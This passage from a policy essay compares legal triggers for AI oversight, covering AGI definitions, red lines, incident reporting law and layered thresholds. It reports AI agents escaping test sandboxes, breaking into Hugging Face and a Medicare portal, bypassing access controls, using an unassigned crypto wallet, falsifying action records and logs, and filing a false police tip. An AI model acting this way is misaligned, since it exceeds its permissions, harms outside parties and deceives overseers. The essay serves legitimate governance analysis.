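The ladder in the table comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which placed leading models on the first rung, "Emerging AGI", and what people usually mean by AGI on a higher one. The definition based on learning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His ARC-AGI tests present unfamiliar puzzles, because a system that has practised a task extensively may perform it well without being quick to learn anything else.

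Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might get different results. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things. A capable enough system would satisfy all of them, but a ban that took effect only then could come too late.

Companies and governments can also gain from the choice of definition, since it affects when a company can announce success and when regulation begins. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. In the Microsoft contract, OpenAI wrote the original definition and both companies had money at stake. The panel moved certification outside the companies, but they kept the power to revise the terms and removed the trigger six months later.

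The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because AI's effects on the world do not change suddenly when a system reaches some level of generality. Businesses and institutions take years to absorb a new technology, even if its makers call it AGI.

This doesn't rule out a legal threshold. The law often sets adulthood at 18, even though people mature gradually. As Schauer explained, a rule can be worth following even where it fits badly. But lawmakers need a better reason for where they draw a line when the consequences of crossing it are more severe, and an outright ban is among the most severe. AI capabilities could jump sharply if AI took over AI research and greatly sped up progress, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want to limit the models that companies use for that work. In that case, the milestone would be one specific ability,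 which regulators could test for without defining general intelligence.

### Defining AGI by test scores

AGI can be defined with some precision. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and provides a battery of tests for them. The battery follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had until then argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who had studied it in people.

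The battery has ten parts, each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. A legislature could adopt the battery and define AGI as any system that scores at least 95% in independent tests. Developers would know the rule in advance, and no panel would have to decide what the term means.

Abilities arrive unevenly, though, and a total hides this. GPT-5 earned full marks in two parts and nothing in long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, so a very high score in one area should not make up for a serious gap in another. It varies how heavily the gaps count by using a family of averages:

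M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a score between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the weak areas. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 the same ten scores give about 49%. As p approaches zero the result falls to zero, because one of the scores is zero. If a law set its threshold at 50%, the choice of p would decide whether it covered GPT-5.

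Drafters could write one average into law, but they would still have to show that the total tracks danger, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A model with poor long-term memory could still break into computers. Extraordinary skill in one area can't raise that part of the score above ten points, so a superhuman hacker with several weaknesses could score lower than a system that was ordinary at everything. A well-educated adult is also not especially dangerous. Much of the worry about AGI concerns speed, numbers and access, such as a million copies working day and night inside important computer systems, which the battery was not designed to measure.

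### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* explains that Executive Order 14434 changed the government's vocabulary without changing which technologies federal law covers. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes a program that recommends films. If Congress banned "super intelligence" as the order defines it, the ban would cover most of the AI now in use.

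The new name has also caused some confusion. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both the old and new terms on agencies' websites in December. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near actual superintelligence.

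The name "super intelligence" could later acquire a legal meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Wiley Rein notes that the proposal is to include possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress replaced that definition with one limited to highly capable systems, every federal law that relies on it would cover fewer systems, including laws unrelated to frontier models.

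## The case for judging AI by what it does

If oversight depended on what AI systems do, nobody would need to decide whether a system counts as AGI. An official would ask whether it broke into a computer, deceived the people running it or hurt someone. Supporters disagree about whether to judge the system's behaviour or the company's, and about whether officials should act before anyone is harmed.

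### Red lines, human conduct, incidents and liability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants "behavioural red lines", acts that an AI system must never carry out even if a user asks for them. He argues that a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to define what it means for it to be safe, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want it to do (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

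Western and Chinese scientists signed an early list of AI red lines in March 2024. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024), it ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, or that act to increase their own power unduly. Russell and eight co-authors published a longer list in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which includes breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human and advising on weapons of mass destruction. They thought a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere, and they admitted that some of theirs fall short. For example, the usefulness of advice about a weapon depends partly on who receives it, and countries define defamation differently. They also stressed that listing a red line did not mean they wanted it in law.

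Red lines of this kind let officials act before a violation. Russell and his co-authors want developers to give strong assurance in advance that a system will stay within the lines, as nuclear and aviation companies must for their products. Monitoring and automatic shutdown would provide a second defence, and fines or liability would follow a breach. A model that is very good at hacking could pass if its developer proved that it never hacks without permission, though no developer can yet prove that about a large language model.

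Dean Ball, a policy writer, would regulate the conduct of people and companies. He made the case in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written the day OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in 2024. Murder, theft and fraud are the same crimes whatever technology the offender uses, so in his view lawmakers should mostly rely on existing law and update it where AI makes new crimes possible. He contrasts this with rules about particular uses of AI, such as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans, among other practices, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. During the GPT-4o demonstration, an OpenAI researcher turned on his phone's camera and asked the model to guess how he was feeling. A manager can lawfully guess an employee's mood by looking at her face, and Ball sees no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing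 the same. One possible reason is that software, unlike a manager, can watch 500 faces all day.

Other supporters want incidents to trigger duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reporting duties let regulators learn of dangers they could not otherwise know about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on the experience of other industries, where such reports have helped people learn from failures and hold organisations to account.

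Liability makes a developer pay after its system has done damage. The prospect of paying encourages care beforehand, and Dickinson's argument for leaving most AI problems to negligence, fraud and contract law relies on this. But it only works if the victim knows what happened. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and there is a one in five chance that the victim traces it to the developer and wins in court. The developer expects to pay $2 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million on prevention, even though that would avoid $10 million of damage. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by five, but in practice nobody knows the true odds.

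### Why start from behaviour?

Rules about what an AI does, such as breaking into a computer system, come closer to what people worry about than rules about its score on a hacking test, because the score itself harms nobody. Rules about behaviour also don't depend on a theory that connects test scores or the amount of computation used in training to danger.

The law already judges people and companies by what they do. A locksmith can open most front doors, but he breaks the law only if he opens one without permission. The comparison is imperfect, because the law also restricts some dangerous abilities in advance. Pilots need licences, and nobody may keep nerve gas, even with a clean record. The threat of prison also influences a locksmith directly, but it can't influence a model in the same way, so a law about a model's behaviour has to put pressure on the company behind it.

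The difficulty of forecasting is a stronger argument, especially for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes people can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Agents fit those assumptions badly. The paper also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 with new customers at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. No measurement of its training compute or skill would have predicted that behaviour.

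If officials wait for behaviour, they still need a way to choose which developers to watch in the meantime. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose views had prompted Ball's essay, made this point in reply. He agreed that rules about conduct were better than rules about use, but thought them irrelevant when a compute threshold is meant to pick out frontier laboratories for oversight. Ball had accepted such a threshold for reporting. In his essay he called it "basically fine" to require reports on models trained with 10^26 operations or more, because people disagree so widely about what those models will be able to do.

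### How an incident becomes a legal trigger

A law that requires incident reports has to say what counts as an incident, who must report it and by when. In California's SB 53, the definition of a "critical safety incident" is more of a problem than the 15-day reporting deadline. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count even if no one is hurt, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that a developer can judge with any confidence whether the deception shows the required increase in catastrophic risk.

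The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this definition. OpenAI's agents had escaped from the closed environment of their cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents were active in the incident, 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the records of their actions. There is no sign that anyone was injured, so deception is the only category that plausibly applies. Even that category covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was that large. A compute threshold elsewhere in the same law can therefore prevent a duty that seems to depend on behaviour from applying.

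California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition that covers incidents like this one. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of observable events that developers would have to report whether or not harm followed, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack autonomously or circumventing its developer's controls. Frontier developers would also have to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of the model's size. At present, a developer only has to give the incident's date, a brief description, the reason it is reportable and whether the model was in use inside the company, and SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a technical investigation.

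The EU's AI Act places the duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
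- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI *systems*, meaning products set up for some use, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose *models*, the components on which such products run, but never wrote a matching definition of a serious incident. "Property" in the existing definition appears to mean physical objects, and a model can break into a company's servers without damaging any or injuring anyone. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in.

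The Commission has tried to close the gap through guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code for developers does the same and sets reporting deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Neither document binds a court, and it remains unclear how serious a breach must be and whether near misses count.

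OpenAI signed the code and reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other.

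The Act may also miss incidents that involve only internal models, because it clearly applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol publicly on 9 July, during the incident. Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent.

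### OpenAI's published cases

For most of 2026, AI companies decided for themselves which incidents to disclose. After journalists exposed another case of misbehaving agents, Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quoted OpenAI admitting that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases and a new disclosure framework covering unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

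A month later the total had reached 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June and came to light only months afterwards. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In one, a government website refused an internal model's request for hospital data. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. In the other, a model looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them.

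In a less serious case, a model from the Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to buy something it needed to finish its task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anybody could steal them. This resembles the hypothetical office assistant that borrowed a colleague's password.

The hospital case also shows why developers benefit from noticing such behaviour early. OpenAI used a second AI model to grade the first one's work, and the grader marked some answers taken from the forbidden data as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders that overlook cheating reward it, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. The case from 6 October also involved a grader, which tried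 to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

### The Medicare breach and Australia's plans

The incident with the largest political effect involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

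OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

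On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This would be wider than the duty in California or the EU, because misaligned behaviour need not hurt anyone.

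Australian ministers plan to create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An observed incident, the Medicare breach, prompted the plan, but the plan includes duties that would apply before anything goes wrong.

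The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm. This would address a weakness in existing law, under which guilt usually depends on a person having meant to do wrong. Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. American law has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when agents break into other people's systems, but courts would face hard questions about intent. It wants Congress to extend the Act to companies that recklessly cause such break-ins.

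Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions can be right, because if one agent will break into a health portal to answer a research question, another may use the same kind of flaw to reach something more valuable.

### The false police tip

Anthropic had similar cases, in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company published an assessment of these attacks in September. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, the model Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic nonetheless considered the misbehaviour narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been set, did not conceal what they had done and sometimes tried to stop.

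In October Anthropic published a second report, this one about unintended actions on real websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners sold. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

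The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company had told it to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the message as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

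Anthropic had forbidden Haiku to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Any list of prohibited acts has this weakness, as Russell's own argument implies, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A broader prohibition would still have covered this case, because Haiku posed as a human witness and impersonating a human is on the list that Russell and his co-authors published.

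Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told outsiders |
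|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

A deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten these delays. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police, so it would have met a 15-day deadline. The same deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did but still more than two months after the breach. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants to combine reporting with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a company could otherwise delay its obligations by not looking.

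### Would a capability tier have flagged Haiku?

Anthropic, which sets safeguards by capability tier, launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 with its ordinary set, AI Safety Level 2, because tests had found only a limited risk that the model would help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Two of its larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, already had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

A higher tier would probably have made no difference in the police case. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, quotes Anthropic as expecting the ASL-3 safeguards to make Claude refuse requests on only a very narrow set of topics. Those safeguards would not stop a model from submitting a web form. Supporters of tiers can fairly answer that tiers are meant for catastrophes, not for incidents like a message that ended up in a spam folder.

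Behavioural evidence from before the release was no better at predicting the incident. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said Haiku 4.5 had shown less misaligned behaviour in automated tests than the two larger models, and called it the company's safest model by that measure. An official ranking models by those tests would also have put Haiku near the bottom of the list for scrutiny, and only its behaviour on a real website gave a reason to look more closely.

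The Medicare breach is less clear-cut. An agent that can break into a government portal has some of the skill described in OpenAI's High tier for cybersecurity. That tier requires tighter security during development, but it doesn't require safeguards against misuse until release, and OpenAI was using this agent internally. A capability tier might therefore have flagged the agent without keeping it away from the portal.

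### When the first case could be a disaster

The most serious objection to judging AI by its behaviour is that some harms are too large to wait for before acting. If the first sign of danger is an engineered epidemic, a reporting deadline is useless and no company could pay the damages. Russell and his co-authors partly accept this objection, saying that penalties after the event may not be enough for high-stakes uses of AI.

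Supporters reply that behaviour includes much more than completed harm. Officials can act on a model's attempt to escape from a test, even if it fails. In February 2026 Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour and performance in tests were producing "flashing warning signals" for policymakers, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). Near misses in ordinary use count as well. To encourage developers to report them, the Institute for Law & AI suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report gain protection from some penalties.

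Whether this reply works depends on how often developers notice break-ins by AI agents in time. Suppose that one in every 1,000 break-ins causes a disaster, and that developers notice one in 20 of the others soon enough to act. Timely warnings then outnumber disasters by about 50 to one, so the chance that a disaster comes before the first warning is only about 2%. If developers noticed one in 1,000, that chance would be about 50%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the delays of 2026 and on whether tests reveal bad behaviour in time, which is disputed. The warnings also have to count under the law, and SB 53 leaves out deception in tests designed to provoke it.

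The calculation depends on small failures and disasters having the same cause. This is plausible when an agent works around restrictions, because the habit that produced a false police tip could do far more damage in a power station. It is much less plausible when a terrorist asks an obedient model for help with a virus, and the terrorist has no reason to report a near miss. A tester can check beforehand whether the model refuses such requests, which is a test of behaviour. But if it answers, someone has to measure its capability to find out whether the answer would help to make a weapon.

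## The case for regulating the developer or combining triggers

Some scholars and lawmakers reject the choice between capability and behaviour because some dangers, such as a terrorist asking a model for help, call for tests of both. Some would regulate whole companies instead of sorting models, while others would combine several triggers or change them over time.

### A billion dollars a year

Dean Ball, the policy writer who favoured rules about conduct, has also argued for using companies' spending to decide which ones to oversee. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer a sample law that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could count spending on compute alone.

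Spending and revenue triggers cover different companies. A start-up that raised $3 billion and spent half of it in a year, before selling anything, would meet the spending trigger, but California's SB 53 would not require a safety plan from it because that duty depends on revenue. A retailer with $5 billion in sales that spent $200 million on a single model above 10^26 operations would need a safety plan under SB 53 but would not meet the spending trigger.

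Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on companies mainly because models change too fast. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Compute is also getting harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing power that runs it count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model that uses it? Two states could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

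They also doubt that a law should use dangerous properties themselves as the trigger. If duties applied only once someone found such a property, developers would have a reason not to look. Some dangers also don't belong to any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

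Ball and Ramakrishnan see a different problem with rules about particular uses of AI. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made companies assess any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs and loans. A company that merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, since it influences who sees the advertisement. Users of a deceptive model can also do little about a fault that arose in training. These objections to regulating uses don't apply to incident reports, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that clearly dangerous behaviour might be a reasonable trigger if lawmakers draft it cautiously.

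Advocates of company-wide rules use banking as their model. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. AI developers are more like banks, since they can change a model, its tools or its monitoring at any time.

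A company-wide duty also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or uses, and report big decisions as they happen. This duty would have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false police tip, because Anthropic made it.

### Split companies and small firms

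One objection is that a developer could split itself up. A company that spends $1.5 billion might form three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with this trick elsewhere, for example through banking regulation's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sudden split would be obvious. The reply is convincing about subsidiaries, since SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

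The case for a $1 billion spending threshold is less convincing on which spending should count. The sample law counts only work aimed at models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spent $1.05 billion could say that $100 million of it went on a narrow speech-recognition product, which would put it below the threshold. Somebody therefore has to apply a loose definition of general intelligence before adding up the spending. The threshold would also become outdated. If a company's spending doubled every year, it would rise from $130 million to more than $1 billion in three years. Still, officials can follow company accounts more easily than training methods.

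The more serious objection is that a spending trigger could miss small firms with strong models. If models well behind the frontier became able to design a biological weapon, the trigger would miss most of the developers that posed the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate set of company rules if there are only a few such firms, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

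They add that the largest developers would still need oversight in such a world, because the newest dangers would probably appear there first. That is a good reason to have company-based rules, but not to rely on them alone. Such rules would cover the office assistant that borrowed a password in the opening example if a large developer had built it, but a different trigger would be needed if it came from a small firm.

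### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

A spending threshold determines which developers to oversee, but not what to require of them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and outside bodies would closely monitor how each developer complied, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. More specific rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing dangerous abilities, would probably follow over time. Some requirements could be specific from the start, because the right level of detail varies by safety practice.

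The recommendation rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators lack expertise and information, though they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

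The assumption about uncertainty fits OpenAI or Google much better than a university laboratory, so this approach pairs well with a trigger that covers only large developers. The greater danger is that governments adopt the principles but never hire the experts. With a vague duty and a weak regulator, companies would judge themselves, much as they do under their own capability tiers.

The incidents of 2026 suggest how a regulator could turn a principle into a rule. If a regulator had told developers in January to "keep tests contained", they would have had to work out how. By autumn, after their models had reached real websites, both OpenAI and Anthropic had cut off live internet access during internal evaluations. A regulator could now easily draft that as a specific requirement, with exceptions by permission.

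### One model through three layers

Principles and rules concern the duties. Lawmakers can also combine the triggers, so that a cheap threshold selects the models to watch, tests decide which safeguards they need, and observed behaviour raises or lowers the level of oversight. An invented law might have these levels:

| Level | What puts a model there | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 training operations | Test for dangerous abilities and report incidents |
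| 2 | Tests find a dangerous ability | Also protect the model from theft and block that kind of misuse |
| 3 | A serious incident | Also have people approve the model's actions on outside systems, and pay for an independent investigation |

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations. Heron enters level 1 before anyone knows what it can do. Tests then show that it gives no useful help with biological weapons but can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. It moves to level 2, and the developer adds filters against hacking requests but does not restrict virologists' requests.

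Four months after release, Heron is working as an agent at an accounting firm. When it finds a file locked, it uses a manager's password, copies the payroll records and deletes the log entry of what it did. Nobody loses money. The developer detects the deletion through its monitoring and reports it to the regulator, which moves Heron to level 3. Heron's abilities have not changed since its release, so a system that relied on capability tests alone would have kept it at the same level.

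Can one incident justify such a change? Suppose 5% of models like Heron have a strong tendency to get round restrictions. In any six months, there is a 60% chance that the developer catches such a model doing it, and a 3% chance that it catches an ordinary model in a similar lapse. After one incident, the probability that Heron has the tendency is

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 51%

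Six months without another incident would bring this down to about 30%, and a year to about 15%. If the developer didn't retrain the model, it would take two years without an incident to get back below 5%. Oversight should therefore increase quickly after an incident and ease slowly. It should ease even more slowly if monitoring is poor, because a clean record is weak evidence when incidents could have gone unnoticed.

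After two years without incidents, the regulator could reasonably let Heron act on outside systems without human approval again. The filters against hacking requests should stay, because good behaviour is a reason to relax safeguards against what a model does unprompted, but not those against what people ask it to do.

However, if an incident only raises the level of models already in level 1, the invented law would not cover a small model that did exactly what Heron did. SB 53 would not cover it either. If a serious incident could bring a model of any size under the law, the law might cover one of the two dangerous models that the threshold missed in the earlier example of 100 models, but only after that model had misbehaved.

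### Thresholds that move with the pace of progress

The levels in Heron's law stay where the legislature set them. Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, instead lets regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. Safeguards would tighten when abilities across the industry surged and relax when progress slowed. A public "Capability Surge Index" would measure the pace over weeks or a few quarters. Officials could depart from the index but would have to explain why publicly.

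Each system would also get a score for how much damage it could spread:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a system's training compute (C) by its autonomy (A) and reach (R). A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta works through an invented "Model X", a research agent that about 400 employees use, with C at 3 × 10^26, A at 0.70 and R at 0.15. The score is 3.15 × 10^25, below an illustrative top tier that starts at 5 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the regulator uses the upper estimates of A and R, 0.85 and 0.25. The incomplete disclosure therefore raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the top tier.

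Model X falls short on two further measures, testing and behaviour. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but most of them work for the developer and others had limited access. Discounting for both leaves 588 hours, below the minimum of 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, add no new users or tools, have outsiders evaluate the agent, and stop it from changing software that other systems rely on until an independent audit is done.

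The design combines compute, capability and behaviour in one calculation, but its use of relative scores is a weakness. If the industry's most autonomous system became twice as autonomous, Model X's upper estimate for autonomy would fall from 0.85 to 0.425. Its score would halve to about 3.2 × 10^25 and it would leave the top tier, although the model itself had not changed. A model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer when its competitors improve. Mehta partly addresses this by having controls tighten immediately after a dangerous result on a capability test, which means the design still needs a fixed threshold as well as a relative one.

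Relaxing the rules in quiet periods is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. Slow lending usually means less risk is building up, whereas a pause in AI progress leaves every dangerous model in service. Mehta defends relaxing the rules partly on political grounds, arguing that rules which visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. The proposal also concedes that no central bank can step in after an AI system has caused a disaster, and that regulators can't audit capability as they audit a balance sheet. Precise-looking capability scores could therefore give false assurance.

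### What California and the White House have combined

California's SB 53 already uses several of these ideas. It selects developers by compute and then by revenue, and collects reports on some incidents. It also has a slow process for changing its thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year in light of technical developments (Governor of California, 2025), but the legislature would still have to act on them.

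*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and publish the reasons for them, while public bodies check the claims. This is close to the first stage that Schuett and colleagues recommended. The Carnegie report treats some basic choices as open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

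Observed behaviour has since pushed the state towards stricter duties. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), issued in September, cited both apparent attempts by people to make biological weapons with AI and cases of AI agents working to defeat their developers' security. Under the recommendations that followed on 18 November, the state would take over setting baseline safety standards from the companies. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the standards would apply to all AI companies, which would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment.

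The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. An emergency order could respond to something a model had done, while a cap would restrict a kind of research before it caused harm. Neither power is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

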